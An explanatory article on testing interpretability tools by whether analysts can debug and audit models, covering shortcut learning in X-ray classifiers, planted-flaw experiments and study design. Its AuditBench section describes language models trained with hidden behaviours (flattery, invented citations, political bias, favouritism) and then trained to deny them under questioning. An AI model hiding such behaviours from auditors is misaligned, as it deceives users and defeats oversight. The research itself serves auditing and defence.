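# Testing interpretability by whether analysts can debug, edit and audit models with it

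## What it means to test interpretability on a real task

Interpretability research aims to make trained machine learning models understandable to people. A neural network learns its behaviour from data and stores it as millions or billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read like ordinary code. Researchers have therefore built tools that describe a model in more familiar forms, such as a heat map over an X-ray or a list of influential training examples.

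Whether such a description is useful is a separate question, and one way to answer it is to give the tool to somebody with a job to do, such as finding out why a classifier fails in one hospital or deciding whether a language model is fit for release. The analyst is the person or AI agent who does the job, the target model is the model under investigation, and the uplift is how much the tool improves the analyst's success. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, called this application-grounded evaluation and ranked it above two less demanding kinds.

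### Why accuracy does not show what a model relies on

Developers usually judge a model by its score on test data held back from training. Those data come from the same places as the training data, so a shortcut that works on one works on the other. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American sources, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. The score was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Mount Sinai supplied more than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases but only a fifth of the other images, so a rule that ranked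 every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, reached 0.861.

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places. It scored 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai only, 0.733 on images from NIH only, and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The network probably achieved much of the 0.931 by telling the hospitals apart. To check, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 images, half from each source, with pneumonia in 5% of the images overall. When the pneumonia rate was the same in both sources, the network scored 0.739 on internal test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

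The hospital is a spurious correlation here: a feature that goes with the label in the training data and has no real connection to it. X-rays give it away easily. A separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to name the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and its heat maps lit up a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. (Those maps belong to the hospital-naming network. They show that the information was there to use, and leave open whether the pneumonia network used the token.)

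Testing a model at an outside hospital helps, but it can miss shortcuts and doesn't explain why performance falls. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the COVID-19 detectors of the day, whose makers had taken positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. However, patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in much the same way in both collections, so a network could exploit posture and still do well on the outside test. To investigate what the detectors relied on, DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps, which often highlighted the markers that show left and right. When they swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the predictions changed more than when they swapped random patches.

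The explanation helped researchers find a shortcut, but they already suspected there was one, and no similar team worked on the same problem without heat maps. A success story like this shows that a tool can work, but not how often it does or how much of the success was due to the tool.

### The tools

Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a relevance score for the output. On an image, the scores make a heat map. The simplest version uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) points out that an important feature can have a gradient of zero because the function is flat there. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a blank input to the real one, then multiplying by the difference between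 the two inputs, so that the scores add up to the change in the output. LIME changes the input at random many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple weighted sum to them, using the weights as scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, a feature's average contribution over all combinations of the other features. Since *T* features have 2^*T* combinations, SHAP approximates this average. LIME and this form of SHAP are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, while gradient methods are white-box tools, which need access to its internals.

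Concept methods start from an idea the analyst supplies, such as "stripes". In the best-known one, TCAV, the analyst collects pictures with and without stripes and runs them through the model. A simple classifier then finds the direction in the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute for each input) that separates the two groups. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the model's score for that class. The method can only test concepts the analyst thought of.

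Training-point ranking orders the training examples by their estimated effect on one prediction. Influence functions, the usual technique, estimate without retraining how the model's error on a test case would change if a training example counted for slightly more or less.

Researchers mostly apply sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models. Each number in a language model's activations tends to be involved in many unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret on its own. An SAE is a second network that learns to approximate an activation vector *a* as a sum of feature directions from a large dictionary, *a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where nearly all the coefficients *f* are zero for any one input. Its training penalises both bad reconstructions and too many active features. People, or another language model, then look at the texts on which a feature is active and propose a name for it,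 as a hypothesis about what it represents.

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. The analyst adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations, so that *a* becomes *a* + α*v*. The direction may come from an SAE, or from the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Steering is also a rough check on a feature's label. If a feature really represents flattery, increasing it should produce more flattery.

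People apply all of these to a model after training, so the literature calls them post-hoc methods. The model is usually dense, meaning an ordinary network trained without constraints to make it readable. The alternative is to build a model that is readable from the start. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, take this distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and give examples of interpretable-by-design models. A falling rule list is a series of if-then rules, read from the top, in which the estimated risk drops with each rule. A generalised additive model gives each input variable its own curve and adds up the results, so a doctor can inspect the curve for age by itself.

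Post-hoc methods can be applied to existing models without hurting their performance. Critics doubt that a model not designed to be explained has a faithful explanation short enough to read. Models designed to be readable need testing too. Madsen and colleagues cite attention, a component of language models whose weights seem to show which words mattered. Published studies reached contradictory conclusions on whether they do. A weighted sum of ten thousand variables is also "interpretable" in form, but it has too many terms for anyone to keep in mind.

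### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that much of the field judged explanations by "you'll know it when you see it". That gave no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples). They started by asking why anyone wants an explanation. Sorting mail by postal code doesn't need one, because mistakes do little harm and the problem is well studied. People need explanations when a model's designers cannot write down everything they want, as when nobody can list all the ways a credit model might discriminate. A person then has to look at the model's reasoning and catch what the formal objective left out. On this view, it makes sense to judge an explanation by what it helps people catch.

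In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts carry out the real task, or a shortened part of it if the full one would take too long or attract too few volunteers, and the experimenter measures whether they find more errors, learn new facts or discriminate less. This takes more resources than other kinds of evaluation, because experts' time is scarce and the experiment needs careful design. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), for example, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience each diagnosed 20 real cases and wrote their answers as free text. Application-grounded evaluation suits any claim that a method helps in a particular application. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a demanding baseline, namely how well people do the task with explanations that other people wrote.

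In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. The pool of participants is larger and cheaper. It fits when experts are out of reach, or when the question is a general one, such as which form of explanation people grasp best under time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three experiments. In a forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, right or wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change in the input to alter it. Madsen and colleagues warn against a common economy at this level, which is to replace the people with a simulated user; the results come out too optimistic. (An AI agent that audits a model as its actual job is a different case, since its success is the outcome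 of interest and stands in for nobody.)

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants, so it needs no recruitment or ethics approval. The researcher computes a formal property, such as sparsity, as a proxy metric. A typical experiment shows that a new method gives sparser explanations than its rivals, or improves the accuracy of a model type that people already find readable. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy or the model type, and possibly while a method is immature or where experiments on people would be unethical.

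The condition about earlier validation matters most. Sparsity is worth maximising if sparse explanations help people, but computing sparsity cannot show that they do. Once the proxy is fixed, optimisation will favour it wherever it differs from real usefulness. Researchers also have to show that success on the simplified tasks of human-grounded evaluation goes with success on the real task.

The meaning of "functionally-grounded" has also drifted. Madsen and colleagues use it for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Faithfulness is desirable, but it doesn't guarantee that an explanation is useful, since a printout of every weight would be perfectly faithful and help no one.

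### One heat map at three levels

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) opens with a case that suits all three levels. An engineer receives a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays, but she hasn't been told that it relies on a hospital tag in the image.

Suppose one referral clinic supplied 2% of the knee X-rays, nearly all of its patients had arthritis, and its tag appears on every image it sent. The network has learned to predict arthritis whenever it detects the tag and to use the knee joint otherwise. Its test accuracy is excellent because the tagged knees in the test set are also arthritic, but it will misdiagnose healthy people once the clinic begins to X-ray them.

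At the functional level, an experimenter computes heat maps for tagged images and measures how much of the heat falls inside the outline of the tag. A score of 90% would be a clear pass. Adebayo and colleagues instead use an index of visual similarity to compare each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag. In both versions, the experimenter must know about the tag beforehand to choose the images and draw the outline.

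At the human level, volunteers look at X-rays with their heat maps and predict the network's answer. After a few examples they notice that heat on the tag goes with "arthritis", and they predict better than a group that sees no maps, so the method passes again. But the task doesn't require them to judge whether a network ought to use that part of the picture, and a volunteer who takes the tag for medical equipment can still get every answer right.

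Now the engineer has an afternoon to decide whether to deploy the network. She draws 20 images at random and studies their heat maps. The chance that none of the 20 carries the tag is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Two engineers in three would therefore see 20 maps centred on knee joints, each accurately showing how the network handled that image, and would approve the network. Some of the others will dismiss the bright tag as noise, reasonably, since Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps can highlight a tag that the model ignores. If three quarters of the engineers who see the tag act on it, the method with 90% overlap prevents about one bad deployment in four.

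The heat map was accurate, but the engineer failed to find the right image. A cruder tool that sorted all the heat maps and put the unusual ones first might score lower on overlap but help engineers stop more deployments.

A baseline of human explanations helps show why engineers given a heat map fail to stop the deployment of a flawed model. Researchers can give a second group of engineers a note from a radiologist who has gone through the data, such as "the network predicts arthritis whenever this clinic's tag is present". If this group stops the deployment and the heat-map group does not, the task is feasible and the heat map is the problem. If neither group stops it, the problem is something else, perhaps that the engineers do not feel entitled to say no.

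Adebayo and colleagues ran an experiment close to this last level, in which 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. About half of them had trained a model before. Participants who did not know what flaw to look for did not conclusively reject the flawed models with any of the tools they were given.

### The matrix of tasks and methods

Each such experiment tests one tool on one task. To generalise across experiments, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well people do that task with that method. In their example, one cell records how much a decision tree fewer than four levels deep helps doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. With enough cells filled, matrix factorisation, a standard technique also used to recommend films, could describe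 each task and method by a few hidden factors and predict which method would suit a task nobody has tried yet.

They guessed at some of the factors. Tasks may differ in whether the analyst wants the model's general pattern or the reason for one decision, in how much time and expertise the analyst has, and in which part of the problem the designers left unspecified. Methods may differ in the units of their explanations (such as raw pixels or diseases), how many units a person must take in, and how those units combine. Cheap human-grounded experiments could test these guesses one at a time. Filling in the matrix would be expensive, since each cell requires a study in a real application, and they wanted shared collections of tasks with experts available to do them.

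Few interpretability papers include studies with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues searched 18,254 papers on explainability for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, included a human study of any sort. A survey in *Position* (2026), which used a language model to classify papers, found that 11% had user studies, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The two counts cover different literatures, and the 2026 survey left out human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common, so the true share is uncertain, though both counts are low.

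Medical imaging is one of the better-studied areas. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations, with a median of 10 clinicians each. Of the 33 that explicitly measured understanding, 25 reported a benefit. Accuracy gains are harder to credit to the explanation. In one of the sounder studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and heat maps, but the gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting a wrong answer, and two of those found a benefit. In another, the experimenters deliberately included cases that the AI got wrong, and clinicians went along with it in 86%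 of them. The experimenters could measure this only because they knew the right answers in advance.

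## Planting a flaw and proving that the model has it

When an analyst reports a flaw in an ordinary model, there is often no way to check the report, because nobody has a complete list of the model's flaws. A report of no flaws is even harder to check, because the analyst may have missed something. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting a flaw themselves. They then know what a correct report contains, so they can score the analysts and measure how much a tool helps.

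The experimenter chooses a flaw, alters the training data to teach it, trains the model, verifies that the model has acquired the flaw, and builds a comparison model without it. The verification is needed because altering the data does not guarantee the flaw. If a network trained on tagged X-rays ignores the tag, an analyst who approves it is right, but an experimenter who skipped the check would count the approval as a mistake. The comparison model is needed because an analyst who rejects every model will catch all the flawed ones, and the experimenter will only notice the problem if some of the models are sound.

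### Where a bug enters

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts the bugs of supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) by where they enter the process. Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise a loss *L*(*X*, *Y*; θ) on inputs *X* and labels *Y*. Prediction then applies the trained function *f*<sub>θ</sub> to a new input *x*.

- Data contamination is a defect in *X* or *Y*, such as a spurious correlation or a batch of wrong labels.
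- Model contamination is a defect in θ. A coding error may reset some weights to random values, or a layer may accidentally stay fixed during training.
- Test-time contamination is a defect in the new *x*. The image may be of a kind that the training set lacked, or the software may have prepared it differently from the training images.

Adebayo and colleagues planted four of these six examples. For wrong labels, they flipped 10% of the labels in a task that involved telling birds from dogs. The resulting network classified 88% of test images correctly, compared with 94% for a network trained on correct labels. For damaged weights, they reset the layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one after another from the output end. For unfamiliar inputs, they gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet.

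Some of these bugs need more proof than others. An experimenter who resets a layer knows that the layer is damaged, and one who gives a digit classifier images of clothes knows that the input is wrong. But an experimenter who contaminates the training data has to test whether the network learned the intended flaw.

The remaining bug, a spurious correlation, shows how to prove that a model has a planted flaw. Adebayo and colleagues used the outlines supplied with the bird and dog photographs to cut out the animals, then pasted all the birds onto sky backgrounds and all the dogs onto bamboo forests. They trained a small network on these images and tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. It labeled 97% of them as the animal paired with that background in training. It also scored 97% on images with birds on sky and dogs in bamboo forest, so ordinary test accuracy did not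 reveal the problem.

The test on empty backgrounds shows that the background alone is enough to produce an answer, but it doesn't show what happens when the background and the animal don't match. A network that learned both cues could still call a bird in a bamboo forest a bird, and the planted flaw would then do little harm on the images that matter.

### The contamination function and the spurious score

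In their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues used a measure that directly addresses disagreement. They first wrote the planting step as a contamination function, SCF(*x*, *y*, *c*), which takes an image *x*, its label *y* and a signal *c* and returns an altered image. In one of their tasks, a network assigns X-rays of children's hands to one of five stages of bone development. The function pastes a hospital tag onto every training image labeled "pre-puberty" and leaves the others unchanged. The experimenter then trains a network on the altered set in the usual way.

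The three signals were a tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of stripes and a blur over the background. Each signal appeared with only one class, called the spurious aligned class. Each also covered a known part of the image, which an ideal explanation would mark. Somebody who knows the field still has to decide that a signal is spurious, because no algorithm can determine from the data alone that a hospital's initials have no bearing on the age of a child's bones.

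The spurious score measures how far a network depends on a signal. For a signal *c* with aligned class *j*, it is

SC(*c*, *j*) = P[ *f*(*x* with *c* added) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* ].

This measure uses images that lack the signal and that the network does not assign to class *j*. It is the share of these images, whatever their labels, that the network assigns to *j* after the signal is added.

Suppose an experimenter has 200 hand X-rays without tags. The network under test classifies 40 of them as pre-puberty, so she sets those aside and pastes the tag onto the other 160. The network now classifies 144 of the 160 as pre-puberty, which gives a score of 144/160 = 0.90. She repeats the test on a network trained on the unaltered images. It classifies 45 of the 200 as pre-puberty. After she tags the other 155, it classifies 6 of them as pre-puberty, for a score of 6/155, or about 0.04.

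Setting aside the images already in class *j* is important. If she had tagged all 200 images and counted every pre-puberty answer, the second network would have scored 51 out of 200, or about 0.26. That would look like a moderate dependence on the tag, even though the tag caused almost none of those answers.

Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85 for any planted signal, and normal if its score is below 0.1 for all three signals and all classes. For the hand X-rays, this means checking 15 scores, since a network that ignores the tag might still react to the blur. They also trained five models for each condition from different random starting points and averaged the results, so that one odd training run could not decide the outcome.

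The gap between the two cut-offs keeps the comparison clean, but it limits the experiments to models that follow a signal nearly always or hardly ever. A network that switched its answer for 80 of the 160 tagged images would score 0.5 and belong to neither group. A model also counts as "normal" only with respect to the signals on the list. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture network that had relied on the type of X-ray scanner, and a normal model could have a similar dependence without failing any of the 15 tests.

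### Hidden behaviours in 56 language models

A language model writes free text, so the planted flaw is usually a behaviour rather than a link between a signal and a class. Researchers call a model deliberately trained to misbehave a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest varied collection of such models for testing auditors. It contains 56 target models built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. Each target plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours.

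Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One target invents citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety. Another leans towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the target on 3,000 conversations in which another language model had been instructed to act out the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones so that the target would otherwise behave normally. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the target on 40,000 invented documents about a model called PRISM-4, describing tests in which researchers observed the behaviour. The documents never instruct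 the target to behave that way, but it does so when a later prompt identifies it as PRISM-4.

The benchmark uses both training methods because the way a flaw gets into a model can affect how easy it is to find. Earlier work had suggested that training on synthetic documents leaves traces that simple interpretability techniques can detect. A benchmark that used only one training method might therefore reward a tool for detecting that method's traces.

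Many of the finished targets would describe their hidden behaviour to anyone who asked, so an auditor would need no tool to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained every target further not to confess. An automated questioner tried to extract admissions, and a language model rewrote the answers to remove them. Half of the targets trained on the rewritten answers as examples to follow. The other half also trained on the original admissions as examples to avoid. Both halves saw more demonstrations of the behaviour itself, so that this training would not remove it. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 targets.

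Each of the training's two aims has its own check. To measure behaviour strength, a language model graded each target's responses to 50 scenarios that should bring out its behaviour. It used a ten-point scale, and the strength is the share of scenarios graded at least 5. The untrained Llama model took the same test for comparison, which is necessary because ordinary language models flatter people too. All 56 targets showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model, even after the training against confession.

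The confession rate is the share of responses in which the target explicitly describes or acknowledges its behaviour, again over 50 prompts that it had not met in training. A target that flatters the user has displayed its behaviour without confessing to it. Confession fell substantially after the extra training, and it fell further in the targets that had seen admissions as examples to avoid. Targets trained on documents still confessed more readily than those trained on demonstrations. (The confessions that Sheshadri and colleagues recorded before this training were useful in their own way, as further evidence that the behaviour had taken hold.)

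Even with these checks, if analysts find more flaws in the document-trained targets than in the others, the cause might be the training method, or it might be that these targets misbehave more often and so give analysts more to notice. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, point out that the 56 targets do not control for how often each one misbehaves. For their own study, they trained small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods for each quirk. They then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of a quirk showed it about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all of them showed the quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the reference version's.

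### How planting goes wrong

Planting a flaw can fail because the model doesn't learn it, which a spurious score or a strength test will reveal. Less obviously, the model can learn the behaviour without the condition that should trigger it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted three biases in models that answer medical questions, one of which was to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Suppose such a model picks that diagnosis for 90% of the test cases about women, but still picks it 85% of the time when the experimenter removes the patient's sex from the same cases. This model over-diagnoses arthritis in everybody, so an analyst who reported a bias against women would be wrong.

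Wang and colleagues therefore measure two rates, one on cases with the trigger, which should be high, and one on matched cases without it, which should be low. Szablewski and colleagues ran a similar test and found that their trained models showed the quirk in 0.14% of responses to unrelated prompts on average, and in 1.0% at worst. Models with no planted quirk showed it in 0.02% of responses, which the researchers attributed to imperfect prompts and grading errors by a language model. When they instructed models to show a quirk instead of training them to, it appeared in as many as 12.5% of unrelated responses, so they left those models out of their main comparisons.

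A model can also learn a second flaw that nobody planned. After the first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour other than the planted kind. In 20.3% of them, the target conspicuously continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's next message as well. Nearly all of these transcripts, 2,235 of 2,240, came from targets that had trained on admissions as examples to avoid, a step meant to make them harder to audit. The cause was a mistake in that training data, where on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer.

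Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected targets and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected target, the rate of invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a set of test prompts, and the remaining cases were false alarms by the grader. An unplanned flaw like this can distort results in either direction. An analyst may correctly report it but get no credit because it wasn't planted, or the invented user messages may contain hints about the planted behaviour. Flaws already in the original Llama model cause the same grading problem, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove those.

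Wider damage is harder to spot because no single symptom stands out. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 models from a published collection in which each model applies a hidden rule to yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a certain car. The models, which had been trained to reply with a single word, scored 85.7% as high as the original model on a test of general conversation. One gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. An auditor who questions such a model will learn little, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that questioning is a poor method when the training has damaged the model's ability to answer.

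To catch this, Wang and colleagues test general knowledge and conversation alongside the planted behaviour. They also test whether a language model can tell the target's written reasoning on school mathematics problems from the original model's. If it does no better than chance (50%), the target reads naturally. All eleven earlier projects they reviewed had measured how often the behaviour appears, four had measured general knowledge, and none had fully measured conversation quality. They list Sheshadri and colleagues as measuring only how often the behaviour appears, though the retrained targets did get some further checks. Three of these targets kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on tests of following instructions, but they sometimes wandered off topic or made up facts about themselves.

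Finally, a model may reveal its flaw, and its ordinary output can do so as clearly as a confession under questioning. Szablewski and colleagues gave samples of each model's normal responses to a language model that had not been told about the quirk and asked it to guess what the quirk was. The guesses were useless for most of the models, but the grader got a fair idea of the quirk in a group trained on documents about submarines. They excluded that group from the main results. Otherwise, a tool that reads internal activations would have been credited with finding something already visible in the responses.

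Training that plants a flaw can also leave an unnaturally obvious trace in the model's activations. Wang and colleagues look for this trace by running the original and target models on ordinary web text, subtracting the original's average activations from the target's, translating the difference into words, and counting how many of the words relate to the planted behaviour. How far results on planted flaws apply to natural ones depends partly on whether natural flaws leave similar traces.

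One remedy is to pull the finished target part of the way back towards the model it came from. Wang and colleagues average the two sets of weights,

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*<sub>original</sub> + *q* *W*<sub>target</sub>,

where *q* = 1 gives the fully trained target and *q* = 0 gives back the original model with no flaw in it. In their medical models, this preserved general ability and natural output better than training alone. A small *q* may also wash out the planted behaviour, so the experimenter has to measure its rate again at each setting before giving the model to an analyst.

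## Designing the study: analysts, comparison arms and scoring

An experimenter with a flawed model and a sound one for comparison still has to decide who looks for the flaw, what help each group gets and what counts as success. These choices can change the conclusion. In 2021 and 2022, two overlapping teams tested the same explanation methods with the same three fraud analysts, who reviewed purchases from the same online retailer. The 2021 team concluded that explanations made the analysts more accurate, but the 2022 team found no benefit. The analysts were looking for fraud, not a flaw planted in a model, but testing a debugging or auditing tool involves the same decisions.

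### Who the analysts are

Experts give the most direct evidence, but there are often too few of them for a large study. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) recruited all three analysts available for the fraud studies.

Lay people are easier to recruit than experts, so an experimenter can get enough of them to detect a small effect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total to test whether people make better decisions with a model they can read. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

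In the first experiment, 1,250 Americans estimated apartment prices in Manhattan. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds the results. The experimenters randomly divided the participants into five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four all saw the same predictions, but their models had either two or eight features, with the weights either shown or hidden. After practising on ten apartments, participants moved on to twelve new ones. For each, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high.

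People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were far better at guessing its predictions, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, although following it would have made them more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, seeing the weights made people stay closer to the inflated prediction, by about 0.2 standard deviations. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the United States as a whole, gave much the same results.

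Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group, so a study with a handful of experts could not have done it. But the result may not hold for specialists, because an estate agent might have questioned the three bathrooms whether or not they saw the model's weights.

AI agents can repeat a task thousands of times at little cost. The answer may also be in their training data, so the study needs separate checks for this.

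### What the control arm gets

The choice of control arm determines what an experiment can measure. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous falls in patients' blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a model's predictions and explanations than with their own judgement alone. But no arm gave them the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions may account for all of the improvement.

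The fraud studies avoided this mistake. The retailer's model scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves purchases below 500 and rejects those above 617, and the analysts mainly review the ones in between. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) compared analysts' decisions when they saw the purchase details alone, the details with the score, and the details with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME or from one of two methods for models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) and TreeInterpreter. Adding the score made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy.

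Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the comparison with 500 purchases in every arm, up from 200 in each control arm and 300 in each explanation arm in the 2021 experiment. They also added two placebo arms, one with explanations made of randomly chosen features and the other with features that have no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The real explanations should beat the placebos if their content is useful, but the placebos should help just as much if the benefit comes from any explanation making people think harder.

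| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost to wrong decisions (%) | Seconds per decision | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| Details and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 |
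| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly change revenue lost or accuracy, but TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations.

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once between the two experiments, so it is hard to say why the results disagree. In the 2021 experiment, half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% in reality, and the analysts could only accept or reject a purchase. In the 2022 experiment, the analysts saw fraud at its real rate and could also pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. The new measure of revenue lost cannot fully account for the disagreement, because the explanations did not improve plain accuracy in 2022 either.

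With fraud at 15%, each arm of the 2022 experiment contained only about 75 fraudulent purchases, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 20 percentage points or more in the share that analysts caught. Its result is therefore stronger evidence against a large improvement in catching fraud than against a modest one.

For tools that read a model's internals, the best simple method is a more informative control than an arm with no help, which is too easy to beat. Suppose analysts find a planted flaw in 20% of attempts when they see only a sample of the model's outputs, in 45% when they can question the model freely, and in 50% when they can question it and also use a sparse autoencoder. The arm with the autoencoder scores 30 points higher than the outputs-only arm but only 5 points higher than free questioning. An organisation that can already question its models cares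 about the 5 points. Including the outputs-only arm as well shows how hard the task is.

### The same analysts in both arms, or different ones

In a within-subject design, every analyst works both with and without the tool. Analysts differ a lot in skill, and comparing each one with herself removes that difference, so the study needs fewer people. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three fraud analysts, so they had no real alternative. They randomly assigned purchases to the arms, made sure that no analyst saw a purchase twice, and used regression to adjust for differences between the analysts.

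People can carry what they learn in one arm into the next. An analyst who finds a hospital tag with heat maps will look for tags in the next model, even without heat maps. The fraud analysts went through the arms in a fixed order, starting with details, then the score, then the explanations, with TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. They were slower with TreeSHAP than with random features, but Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end.

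Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran into a subtler version of the problem in a pilot. They wanted each person to estimate a price before seeing the model's prediction, so they could measure how far the prediction moved the estimate. But people who had seen the two-feature model's weights on earlier apartments were already making estimates closer to its predictions. In the full experiment, with 1,000 new participants, the researchers collected all twelve of each person's initial estimates before mentioning the model. People again relied on the readable two-feature model no more than on the hidden eight-feature one. Seeing the weights also no longer did harm, perhaps because people who had already priced the odd apartments themselves had noticed the extra bathrooms.

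An experimenter can reduce carry-over by giving each analyst a different target model in each arm and having half of the analysts start with the tool. These steps are not enough if knowing that such flaws exist is a large part of the task. In that case, each analyst should work in only one arm.

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a between-subjects design, randomly assigning 61 people with no formal background in AI to one of two tools for learning how language models produce text. PatchLens, which 32 people used, lets people inspect a model's activations as readable words and copy them from one run into another. Transformer Explainer, which 29 people used, is a popular interactive guide to the architecture of language models. Because each person used only one tool, nobody could carry knowledge from one to the other, but with so few people, random assignment left the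 groups uneven. The Transformer Explainer group started out more interested in AI, by 0.67 standard deviations, and also scored higher on the final test. Adjusting for this and another imbalance barely changed the estimated difference in scores, but a larger study would probably have had smaller imbalances.

### What the analysts know about the flaw

An experimenter can tell analysts exactly what to look for, tell them that something may be wrong, or tell them nothing. A specific hint turns the task into a check of one hypothesis and makes most tools look better. Giving little or no information is closer to an ordinary audit, in which nobody knows the flaw in advance. Under this condition, participants in the 200-person dog-breed study failed to clearly reject flawed models.

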